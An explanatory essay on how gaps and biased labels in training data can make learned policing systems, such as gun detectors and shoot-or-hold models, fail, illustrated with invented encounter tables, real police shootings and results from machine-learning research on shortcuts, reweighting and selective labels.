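# How training-data selection can make a learned policing system fail on inputs it has never seen

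## Learned policing systems and where their training cases come from

A learned policing system is software that performs a police task by following patterns in past examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Developers collect cases, label each one with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the software until its answers mostly match those labels. Police forces use these systems to watch camera feeds for guns, flag officers at risk of misconduct, plan patrols and draft reports.

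Such a system can do well when new cases resemble the ones its developers collected. It becomes unreliable when they differ, or when the old cases were labeled incorrectly. Both problems are likely to be worst in decisions about force. Police shootings are rare, so there are few examples of any particular kind, and much of the information in each file comes from the officers involved.

### Fitting and testing

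Police in Redmond, Washington, received a report of three teenagers in balaclavas waving what looked like rifles. According to *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, a police drone arrived before the officers. Its operators saw in the picture that the guns were airsoft replicas and told the officers, who were still on the road. Suppose a developer wanted software, instead of human operators, to judge whether the guns were real.

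The developer might gather 10,000 images of people holding things. Each image is an input, meaning whatever the camera or file recorded. Someone attaches a label to each input, which is the answer the system should learn to give (here, "real gun" or "no real gun"). An input together with its label is a *training case*. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which start out more or less random. It takes in an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which the developer reads as the probability of a real gun. A second formula, the loss, measures how far this output is from the label. The fitting procedure then changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times, without anyone giving the model a definition of a gun.

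A model with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training cases, so before fitting begins the developer sets some aside at random, say 2,000 of the 10,000, as held-out cases. If the fitted model gets 98% of these right, the developer can expect it to get about 98% right on further images *from the same source*.

That last condition carries a lot of weight. A random split gives both piles the same gaps: if the collection contains no teenager with a replica rifle, then neither the 8,000 images nor the 2,000 contain one. The test score is an average over kinds of case,

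score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …

where p is the share of each kind in the source and a is the model's accuracy on that kind. For a missing kind p is zero, so its accuracy drops out of the sum, whatever it happens to be. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that teenagers with replicas make up a tenth of the cases that police will actually meet, and that the model stays at 98% on everything else. If it gets every teenager right, its accuracy in use is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 100%, or 98.2%. If it gets every one of them wrong, the figure is 88.2%, and all the extra errors fall on teenagers with toys. The held-out score is 98% either way. Testing on 20,000 more images from the same source would pin down the 98% more precisely and still leave the developer with no idea which of the two systems the police had bought.

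### Terms for labels and for gaps

There are two kinds of labels. An *outcome label* records a fact that someone established afterwards, such as "the guns were replicas" in Redmond. A *decision label* records what a person decided, such as "the officer fired" or "the review found the shooting justified". A system trained on decision labels learns to predict decisions, including the mistaken ones.

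The most important mistake with guns is the *false alarm*, an alert or "threat" verdict where there was no threat. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives an invented example that closely resembles the Redmond case. A bystander reports airsoft players trespassing in an abandoned building, police send in a drone, and the drone sees a woman fire a rifle at a man and fires its Taser at her. People make this error too. The paper cites a case in Sweden where three officers shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun.

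Some cases have no label because of an officer's decision. Police learn whether a pedestrian had a weapon only if someone searches them, so the people officers didn't search have no label, and the records cannot show how many of them were armed. Labels that exist only for cases selected by an earlier human decision are called *selective labels*.

The *training distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs among the training cases. For example, nine-tenths of the images used to train a gun detector might show adults holding pistols in good light. *Distribution shift* is any difference between that mix and the mix of cases the system meets in use. A police force creates a distribution shift if it trains a detector on images from ceiling cameras in shops and then runs it on drones.

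Shift has two forms, which call for different repairs. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. In winter, for example, a gun detector's images show more gloves and heavy coats, but the same objects still count as guns. In *concept shift*, the right answer changes for the same input. If a state legalises the open carrying of rifles, a picture of a man walking down the street with one no longer shows an offence, and every older label that says it does is out of date.

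*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of case met in use also occurs in the training data. It fails if a developer collects only encounters with people who can hear, and the system then meets a deaf man who does not react to shouted orders. How the model treats him depends on the pattern it learned from the other cases. That pattern may be a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. If ignoring orders coincided with being dangerous in every training case, nothing in the model's training would lead it to treat the deaf man differently. Testing can also miss a shortcut. If all the gun images, including those held out for testing, come from scenes staged in one corridor, a model can score well by recognising the corridor.

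### The systems in use and who supplies their answers

Police used four kinds of learned systems in 2025 and 2026. Vendors rarely publish their training sets, so this section describes typical practice rather than any particular product.

- Camera gun detection scans security video for weapons. The inputs are photographs and video frames, many of them staged because footage of real attacks is scarce, and annotators supply the labels by drawing a box around each gun they see.
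- Officer risk scores, which departments tend to call early intervention systems, estimate which officers are likely to be involved in misconduct or avoidable force. A training case is one officer's record over some period (complaints, arrests, uses of force, shifts worked), and the label is whether an adverse incident followed, which often means a complaint that the department's own investigators upheld.
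- Patrol forecasts rank places by the crime expected there. A case is a patch of the map during a stretch of hours, and the label is whether police recorded a crime in it.
- Language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage will continue, help to sort emergency calls and write reports. Developers fit them first to an enormous body of general writing, where the label is just the next word, and then to people's ratings of their answers. Little of that material need concern policing. Axon, the company behind the Taser, sells a tool of this kind called Draft One, which writes reports from body-camera recordings, as Spider's Web notes.

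Almost none of these labels reliably records what happened. An annotator looking at a single frame may be no better able to spot a replica than whoever reported the teenagers in Redmond. An upheld complaint is a decision label. A crime is recorded only if someone called the police or an officer saw it.

All four kinds give advice to people. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor who works on policing and technology, distinguished such advice from physical action by robots. Departments used software to predict where crime would occur and who was at high risk of violence, but as guidance for human decisions, whereas a robot could act directly on its own analysis. Advice can still do harm at scale. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), an overview of automation in policing, contrasts the "retail bias" of humans with the "wholesale" bias of algorithms. A faulty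 gun detector makes the same mistake on every camera that runs it, while an officer's bad habit affects only that officer's encounters.

### Whether any system decides to fire

As of the end of November 2026, no known news report described a police force that lets a learned system decide to fire a weapon. Such a force may still exist, because the coverage is mostly American and a force could keep a trial quiet. Armies have gone further. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the operator.

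Neither of the two events usually cited as examples of police "killer robots" involved a learned decision. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas. To end the standoff that followed, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal robot, and detonated it next to him. This was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot to deliver deadly force. *Policing Police Robots* stresses that the robot could not make its own decisions, and Wanebo (2019) accordingly treats it as an extension of the officer at the controls. American police had not used lethal force by robot again, according to an undated policy paper from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school.

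The second event came late in 2022, when San Francisco's lawmakers voted to let police use robots for deadly force (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, Associated Press). Ashley Deeks, a law professor, objected to the nickname "killer robots" in the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, because the machines could not select anyone to use force against and officers would operate them remotely. Lawmakers reversed the vote before the end of the year, after what Gizmodo called a fierce public backlash.

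Some systems fall in between, such as the Chinese AnBot, which, as Joh described it in 2016, could patrol by itself but used its electric riot-control tool only on a remote operator's command. Police can arm a machine without letting software decide when to use the weapon, and the arming of machines is already under way in the United States. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, a post for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Guariglia (2026) argued that companies' own ethical commitments do more than any law to determine whether police arm their drones. Axon paused work on a Taser drone after a public backlash. Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned pilot programs in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones meant to crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him, according to the same post. In November, in *Four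 Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots, though San Francisco's policy against deadly force by robot is at least a partial exception.

A learned system can contribute to a shooting without controlling a weapon, because an officer who responds to a "gun detected" alert expects to find a gun. Requiring a person to approve each use of force does little to solve this, since, as Joh pointed out, that person may have no way to tell how the system reached its conclusion.

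### Asaro's argument about automating force

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2016) gives the best-known argument against taking the second step. He describes a "deadly design problem", which is how to design a robot's interactions with people when its possible actions include violent and lethal force, or whether to rule out such actions from the start. He allows that engineers might build a system that recognises a gesture such as raised hands, but he thinks it is much harder to implement the existing legal guidelines on force. He calls on researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use force on people.

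The guidelines are hard to implement because they rely on human judgement. The American constitutional test, from the Supreme Court case *Graham v. Connor*, is whether the force was reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't list the movements, distances or tones of voice that make a person a threat, but leaves that to the judgement of officers and, later, of courts. Joh made a similar point about Dallas in a remark to a reporter, which appears in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*, saying that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats". A programmer writing rules would have to state openly what counts as a threat, whereas in a learned system whoever labels the training cases in effect sets that standard.

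Officers' own decisions are the obvious source of labels, but a remark by Asaro casts doubt on them. Police nearly always justify lethal force as self-defence, he told a reporter in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, but "a robot has no right to self-defense". If he is right, using records of lawful police shootings to train a robot introduces a concept shift. An officer may lawfully fire at a man who seems to be reaching for a pistol, since waiting to see the pistol could get the officer killed. A robot in the same position can wait, so the same image calls for a different decision. The problem is smaller or absent for shootings in defence of a bystander. The robot's ability to wait is also an argument in its favour, and Joh's article allows that robots might reduce injuries to suspects as well as to officers.

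The other half of Asaro's case, in the April 2016 conference paper *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, is that a machine could carry on past police practice even though people may expect it to be free of prejudice. Data from earlier calls and encounters would shape where automated patrols go. They would go more often to poor and minority neighbourhoods, where they would generate more encounters and arrests, and those arrests would become the data that justified sending still more patrols. Asaro offers this as a forecast. It assumes that police record more crime where there are more police, which is plausible for drug possession, which officers mostly find by looking, but less so for burglary, which victims report themselves.

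Some roboticists think that no longer designing such robots is too mild a response. *No Justice, No Robots* (2023) echoes calls for roboticists to refuse all collaboration with the police. But Asaro's argument is useful to someone judging a particular system because it combines two faults that need separate treatment.

A collection of training cases can have two faults. It can lack certain cases, such as teenagers with replica guns or deaf men, which makes the model's behaviour towards those people unpredictable. It can also have wrong labels, such as when teenagers with replica guns are labelled "threat" because an officer treated them that way on the day. A held-out test from the same collection misses both faults, because it doesn't include the missing cases and it counts the model's answer as correct when it repeats a wrong label. More data of the right kind can fix the first fault. It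 doesn't fix the second if the new labels come from the same officers, and a larger collection may only make the model more confident in their mistakes.

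## What theory says about cases missing from training

Missing cases can make a model fail even when every label it learned from is correct. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 past encounters. In 400 of them, a person points a weapon and ignores commands, and the label is "shoot". In the other 600, the person does neither, and the label is "hold". To separate the effect of missing cases from that of wrong labels, assume that all 1,000 labels are correct, although this would not be a safe assumption about real police records.

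Two simple rules get all 1,000 recorded encounters right, including any that the developer holds out for testing. The *weapon rule* returns "shoot" if the person points a weapon, and the *command rule* returns "shoot" if the person ignores commands.

The system then handles 1,000 new encounters. Fifty involve unarmed deaf people who do not respond to shouted commands, and the other 950 are divided in the same proportions as before.

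| Points a weapon | Ignores commands | Past encounters | New encounters | Right answer | Weapon rule | Command rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 400 | 380 | shoot | shoot | shoot |
| no | no | 600 | 570 | hold | hold | hold |
| no | yes | 0 | 50 | hold | hold | shoot |

The weapon rule is still right every time. The command rule returns "shoot" for all 50 deaf people. Its accuracy is 95%, but about one in nine of the 430 people it marks to be shot is unarmed.

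### Many rules fit the same records

Two yes-or-no features give four possible kinds of encounter (the table omits people who point a weapon but obey commands, since neither set contains any). A rule assigns "shoot" or "hold" to each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The past encounters include only two of the four kinds, so 2² = 4 rules get a perfect score on them: the weapon rule, the command rule, "shoot if either feature is present" and "shoot only if both are". With twenty features there would be more than a million kinds of encounter, and 1,000 records can cover at most 1,000 of them.

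A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a major reason why models fail after deployment. If the procedure selects models only by their score, arbitrary details of the fitting determine which of them it returns, and that model may not be the one its developer intended.

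A very small model can show this. It has three adjustable numbers: one for pointing a weapon, one for ignoring commands and one that is always included. The model adds up the numbers that apply and converts the total into a probability of "shoot". In every past encounter the two features are both present or both absent, so each step of the basic fitting procedure changes their two numbers by the same amount. The records therefore determine the sum of the two numbers, but the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If ignoring commands starts at 0.9 and pointing a weapon at 0.1, then after long fitting the model gives an unarmed deaf person who ignores commands a probability of about 63% for "shoot". With the starting values swapped, it gives about 44%. If the cut-off is 50%, the random starting values determine whether the model's output is "shoot".

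Something similar happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated one. The copies also disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25% of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object.

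The random seed explains only part of the failure. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on the pixelated images, far more than the copies differed from one another, so most of the loss was common to all 50. More data helped a good deal. A larger network that had first learned from 300 million images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated test, and its copies varied less (0.8 points), though still several times more than on the ordinary test. These models are from 2020 and none did police work. But a police force that tests a detector on its own poor footage would still need to repeat the test if the vendor later retrains the detector, even on identical data.

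D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a harder problem, in which the unwanted feature carries information in the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. A police file might contain an equivalent, such as a note that the officer called for backup. In the 1,000-encounter example, by contrast, a model could have used the weapon rule without losing accuracy, but nothing in the records made the fitting procedure favor that rule.

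### Shortcuts

The command rule is a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training cases but fail on held-out ones. Shortcuts work on both but fail when the data change systematically. The intended rule works on the changed data too.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, it did no better than guessing.

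Geirhos and colleagues note that a *convolutional* network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken that shortcut. So a model's design can determine which rule it learns when the training cases fit more than one. A developer who had thought about deaf people could leave "ignores commands" out of the inputs, or force the model to give it little weight. But this requires the developer to anticipate the problem, and one who did would probably have collected the missing cases as well.

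Shortcuts also occur outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. A gun detector could similarly rely on a particular camera's time stamp if most of the gun footage came from that camera.

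### The tank story

The most famous example of a learned shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network got every photograph right, including those the researchers had held out, but failed completely on new ones. It had learned to recognise the weather, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures without tanks on cloudy days.

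*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds that they contradict each other on almost every detail. The tanks are American in some versions and Soviet in others, and the sun shines either on the tanks or on the empty forest. In some versions, the telltale difference is the length of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. Nobody cites a report of the original experiment. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert dropped the word when he retold it in a book that year.

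The story may have begun as a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had checked. According to the essay, the speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal appeared. In related work, the same group removed overall brightness from photographs, so their system may not have been able to learn differences in weather.

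People still repeat the story as fact. *Considering the Environment*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, tells a version in which the time of day is the giveaway.

The essay also argues, more controversially, that unrepresentative training data is a real but exaggerated problem. Developers now routinely brighten and darken their training pictures at random, and they usually start from networks already trained on huge general collections. The essay argues that if the problem were serious and common, critics would have plenty of real failures to cite instead of a fictional one. It points to an experiment in which a car classifier trained on one image collection fell from 57% to 36% accuracy when tested on another, which is still far from useless.

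This is only partly convincing. The pneumonia classifier really did fail in the way the legend describes. Randomly brightening images works because everyone already knows brightness can mislead a classifier, but it doesn't help with a feature nobody suspects. A system can also be useful on average and still fail every time on one kind of person, as the command rule does. But the essay is right that the legend isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

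### Reweighting the cases that exist

If the missing cases are only scarce, a developer can partly correct for that. Let x stand for a kind of encounter, p(x) for its share of the training cases, q(x) for its share of the cases in use, and e(x) for how often a rule is wrong on it. The expected errors are

error in training = Σ p(x) · e(x)

error in use = Σ q(x) · e(x)

where Σ means adding up over all kinds. For the command rule, e is 1 for unarmed deaf people and 0 for the other kinds in the table. Since deaf people have a share of 0 in training and 5% in use, the two errors are 0 and 5%. This is covariate shift, since holding fire was always correct for an unarmed deaf person.

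Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives a way to compute the error in use from training cases:

error in use = Σ p(x) · w(x) · e(x), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The ratio w(x) is called the *importance weight*. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 past encounters had involved unarmed deaf people and were correctly labeled "hold". They would make up 1% of training and 5% of use, so each would get a weight of 5, and every other encounter would get a weight of 95/99, or about 0.96. The command rule would make 10 mistakes on the 1,000 records, an unweighted error rate of 1%. Applying the weights gives 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 5%, which is the rule's error rate in use.

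Weights can also change which rule fitting selects. Suppose the model can use only one of the two features, and that in 20 of the encounters with hearing people, the camera misreads whether the person is pointing a weapon. Without weights, the weapon rule makes 20 mistakes and the command rule makes 10, so fitting selects the command rule. With weights, the totals are about 19 for the weapon rule and 50 for the command rule, so fitting selects the weapon rule.

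In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when such weighting helps. If a model is too simple to express the true relationship, the best weight in large samples is the ratio q(x)/p(x). If the model has the right form, unweighted fitting is best, because the weights only add noise. For moderate samples, the best weights fall between these two, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them by estimating the expected loss. Nobody knows the right form for a model of police encounters, so the argument for weighting is fairly strong in policing.

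The share of each kind of encounter in use is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate the weights without any labels from the new setting. *Considering the Environment* does this by mixing equal numbers of training inputs and inputs from use, then training a second classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a kind of encounter a 5/6 probability of coming from use, the odds are 5 to 1 and the weight is 5. A police department could do this with raw footage from its own cameras before anyone had labeled who in it was a threat.

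Reweighting cannot work for a group with a share of zero in the training data. The weight would be 5% divided by 0, and there would be no training case to attach it to. Reweighting therefore requires every group the system will encounter to appear in training, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a lack of this condition. The textbook gives the example of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students, so it had no samples from healthy older men. According to the textbook, conventional methods probably could not correct for this. The developer of a policing system would repeat the mistake by taking all the "hold" cases from routine traffic stops and all the "shoot" cases from armed standoffs.

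Weighting also requires the input to record the feature that matters. Suppose the files record only "did not comply". In training, everyone with that entry was pointing a weapon, and "shoot" was always right. In use, it is right for 380 of 430 people, or 88%, and the other 50 are deaf. No weight on "did not comply" will separate them from the people with weapons. This is a concept shift, because the right answer has changed for the same recorded input. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) likewise gives a change in important unobserved features as one way concepts shift. The same 50 deaf people can therefore cause either kind of shift, depending on what the department wrote down.

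### Why large weights are unstable

Suppose that unarmed deaf people make up 0.1% of the encounters from which the training cases come and 5% of those where the system is used, so each such case gets a weight of 50. A collection of 1,000 encounters will contain one such person on average, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and an 18% chance of two. The weighted estimate of the command rule's error would be 0%, 5% or 10% respectively, while the true figure is 5%. So even when overlap holds in principle, it can fail in the developer's actual collection.

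For a group on which a rule always fails, the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly

q / √(n · p)

where n is the number of training cases, so n · p is the number of cases expected from the group. With ten expected cases it is about 1.6 percentage points, and with one it is 5 points, as large as the error itself. Fitting a model with such weights is no safer. If one encounter counts as much as fifty, so does every accidental detail of it, such as the street or the man's coat, and the model may learn the coat.

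The textbook recommends a common remedy, capping the weights. In this example, a cap of 10 makes the estimate five times less variable, but it also lowers the average estimate from 5% to 1%, which hides most of the harm to the people the weights were meant to represent.

Sinha and colleagues point out that rare cases cause trouble even without a shift. If deaf people are 0.1% of encounters both in training and in use, their weight is 1, and a model that fails on every one of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of overall accuracy. The police also can't rely on the model's reported probabilities to reveal its mistakes, because, as Sinha and colleagues note, networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

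### A bound on error in a new place

Suppose a developer has labeled cases from one city, wants to sell the system to another, and has only unlabeled footage from the buyer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how large the error in the new city can be. Call the original city the source S and the new one the target T. Let H be the family of rules that the model can express. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the family satisfies

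ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the rule's error rates in the target and in the source.
- D measures how much the two cities differ in ways that matter to this family of rules. Take two rules and find how often they disagree in each city. D is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, as measured on the samples.
- The square-root term allows for the fact that D comes from samples, with m unlabeled cases from each city. The number v, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is: it is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.
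- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in the family achieves.

Suppose the family contains only the weapon rule and the command rule. They never disagree on the past encounters and disagree on 5% of the new ones, so D is 0.10 and half of it is 5%. The weapon rule makes no errors on either set, so λ is 0. Leaving sampling aside, the bound for the command rule is 0 + 5% + 0 = 5%, which equals its true error. The bound for the weapon rule is also 5%, though its true error is zero. The developer can tell from the theorem that something may go wrong, but not which rule to avoid.

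Estimating from a limited sample makes the bound much looser. This small family has v = 1, so with 1,000 unlabeled cases from each city and δ = 5%, the square-root term is about 55 percentage points. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is below 60%, while random guessing would give an error of 50%. With 100,000 cases the term falls to about 7 percentage points. For a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, v is so large that the bound will usually exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing. The bound is mainly useful for identifying what the error depends on.

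The bound also depends on λ, which nobody can measure without labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the best single rule for both places, and that if even that rule does badly, training on the source alone cannot be expected to work. A concept shift between the cities, such as a different law on carrying rifles, can make λ large even if their footage looks identical and D is close to zero. The bound also limits only the average error, so a system with a 5% error rate may make all of its errors on deaf people.

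A few labeled cases from the new city would help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises a mixture of the two error rates,

α · (error on target cases) + (1 − α) · (error on source cases)

The developer can use only the new city's cases (α = 1), which are relevant but few, or only the old ones (α = 0). The best α depends on how many cases there are of each and how much the two cities' cases differ. In an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts, intermediate values worked better than either extreme and better than counting every case equally.

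### People whom police never searched

Every training case discussed so far has had a right answer, but with selective labels, some cases have none. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in a 2017 paper, with bail as a main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him.

For searches, write x for what the records contain about a person, s = 1 if an officer searched that person and s = 0 if not, and y = 1 if the person was carrying a weapon. The records contain y only where s = 1. A model predicts ŷ from x. Its accuracy over everyone is

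Pr(ŷ = y) = Pr(s = 1) · Pr(ŷ = y | s = 1) + Pr(s = 0) · Pr(ŷ = y | s = 0)

where the vertical bar means "among people with". The last factor is the accuracy among people nobody searched, and the records contain nothing from which to compute it. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians pass, officers search 1,000 of them, and the model is right about 900 of those. It would be natural to report an accuracy of 90%. But the model could be wrong about all of the other 9,000 or right about all of them, so its accuracy over everyone could be anything from 9% to 99%. Searching more of the same kinds of people would not narrow this range much.

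An assumption about how officers choose whom to search can narrow the uncertainty. If they chose at random among people with the same x, the searched would be representative of the unsearched with that x, and the developer could weight each searched person by 1 / Pr(s = 1 | x). This is importance weighting, which again requires overlap, because people whom officers never search have a search probability of zero. The assumption is also doubtful, since officers see things that never get into the records. Suppose 1,000 young men are out at night with a hand in a pocket. Officers search 100 and find weapons on 20, so a model learns a rate of 20%. If the officers had picked the men with a visible bulge under the jacket, perhaps only 9 of the other 900 were armed. The true rate would then be 2.9%, and the model's estimate would be about seven times too high. The model could also underestimate the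 rate if officers picked men for reasons that had little to do with weapons and overlooked better signs.

People whom police stop but do not search leave a record without a label, while people whom police never stop usually leave no record at all, so a developer may not know how many of the latter there were or what they looked like. Stop-and-frisk data have both gaps. Methods for repairing them need information from elsewhere, for example from comparing officers who search often with officers who rarely do.

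Shootings also have a selective label. Suppose a developer wants to train a system on whether holding fire would have been safe. If an officer holds fire and nobody gets hurt, the answer is yes. If the officer shoots, investigators can usually establish whether the person had a gun, but they cannot observe what the person would have done if the officer had held fire. The label is missing only when an officer fired, so a system trained on the remaining encounters would learn only from people whom officers chose not to shoot.

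## What theory says about officers' decisions used as labels

Almost every shooting file records the officer's decision to fire and a later decision about whether the shooting was justified. A developer could use these decisions as labels in place of the missing facts. But the decisions can disagree with the facts, and the effect of training on them depends on how the mistakes arose.

### Three labels for one shooting

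On the night of March 18, 2018, two Sacramento police officers investigating vandalism followed 22-year-old Stephon Clark into his grandparents' backyard and shot him dead. They said they mistakenly thought he was approaching them with a gun. According to PBS's *California won't charge officers who killed Stephon Clark*, investigators found only a cellphone, and the state's attorney general concluded that no criminal charges could be sustained.

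If a developer labels the case by what the officers did, the label is "shoot". If the developer uses the result of the review, the label would probably be "justified", which also teaches a system to fire in such a case. If the developer uses what Clark was carrying, the label is "unarmed", and the system should learn to hold fire.

The second label is unclear because three reviews of the police shooting of Stephon Clark answered different questions. Courthouse News reported the attorney general's finding as "justified". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Federal Officials Close Civil Rights Investigation into the Fatal Shooting* reported "insufficient evidence" for civil rights charges. KQED's *Feds Won't Pursue Charges in Fatal Police Shooting of Stephon Clark* reported that the police department's own investigation found no violation of policy or training. A lack of evidence for a prosecution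 does not mean that the officers were right to fire. The California Department of Justice (2026) similarly said that criminal charges were "not appropriate" in the death of John Romero, whom San Diego police shot in 2022. A developer who records such a finding as "justified" adds a judgement that the reviewers may not have made.

Outcome labels need care too, because someone must choose which fact to record. In November 2017, police in Providence, Rhode Island, were looking for a suspect in a white Ford pickup. Booker and Saltzman reported in *When is it necessary for police to shoot a person* that officers fired 40 rounds into a different white Ford and killed its driver. A grand jury still found the shooting justified because the man's driving had put lives at risk. Here, a label for whether he was the suspect may differ from a label for whether he was dangerous.

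Even whether a person is armed can be the wrong basis for deciding to shoot. *Defensive Killing by Police* (Page, 2023), a philosophical article on when officers may shoot in self-defense, retells a customs officer's story about a couple in a parked car. When the officer asked whether there were any guns in the car, the passenger said nothing and quickly leaned forward to open the glove compartment. The officer prepared to shoot, but the man froze before he fired. There was a pistol in the compartment, but the couple had done nothing wrong. A system trained to fire at armed people who reach for their guns would have shot the passenger.

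### Random and systematic errors

A model can learn the right rule from labels that contain many mistakes. Suppose 100 encounters look the same in the records and holding fire was right in all of them, but clerical errors changed 20 randomly chosen labels to "shoot". The other 80 labels still say "hold". A model that gives the more common label for each kind of encounter will give "hold" for all 100, so it will repeat none of the 20 errors in its training data.

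More data makes this kind of error less harmful. With one recorded case, the model has a 20% chance of learning the wrong answer. The chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 6% with five cases and practically zero with 100.

Random errors can still do damage when the right answer varies between encounters that look alike in the file. Let s be the share in which "shoot" is right. If a fifth of the "hold" labels flip, the recorded share becomes

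s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

which exceeds one half when s is above 37.5%. If "shoot" was right in 40 of 100 cases, the flips add 12 more, and the model learns to shoot in all 100. The cut-off matters too. A police force that wants an alert whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 10% would get a false alarm in every one of the original 100 encounters, because the model now gives each of them a probability of 20%.

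Systematic errors are worse. Suppose officers in poor light often mistook phones for guns, and fired in 60 of 100 recorded cases where the person was holding a phone. "Shoot" is now the more common label, so the model returns it in all 100 cases and is wrong every time, whereas the officers were wrong 60 times. More data with the same pattern would not help. A held-out test would favor the wrong rule, because "shoot" matches 60% of the labels and "don't shoot" matches only 40%. A model that reports probabilities would give "shoot" a probability of 60%, which accurately predicts what officers do but doesn't show what they should do.

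The 60% figure is invented. Page describes an experiment by Aveni in which 307 officers watched videos of what looked like a burglary, mugging or robbery. In poor light, actors turned and reached into their clothing, then showed a weapon, an object such as a phone or wallet, or an empty hand. The officers shot 38% of the unarmed people. If all those decisions became training cases of a single kind, "hold" would be the more common label and the model would do better than the officers.

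The share of "shoot" labels could still rise above half in at least two ways. First, an average of 38% could consist of 66% in the darker half of the scenes and 10% in the lighter half, and a model that can detect brightness would then learn to shoot in the darker scenes. Second, the department might record shootings more often than other encounters. Suppose officers fire in 38 of 100 encounters with unarmed people. If the department opens a file on every shooting but on only 25 of the other 62 encounters, 38 of the 63 files, or 60%, will be labeled "shoot".

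A low error rate across all shootings is therefore little reassurance. Page calculates that at least 12.8% of the people in a dataset of Los Angeles County sheriff's department shootings from 2005 to 2010 were unarmed. In 7.3% of Philadelphia police shootings from 2007 to 2013, an officer misread an unarmed person's movement or harmless object. Both figures are below the 20% that did no harm in the first example. But these mistakes are concentrated in encounters where someone reaches for or holds something, and in both places they disproportionately affected Black people. In those encounters, the wrong label could easily be more common than the right one.

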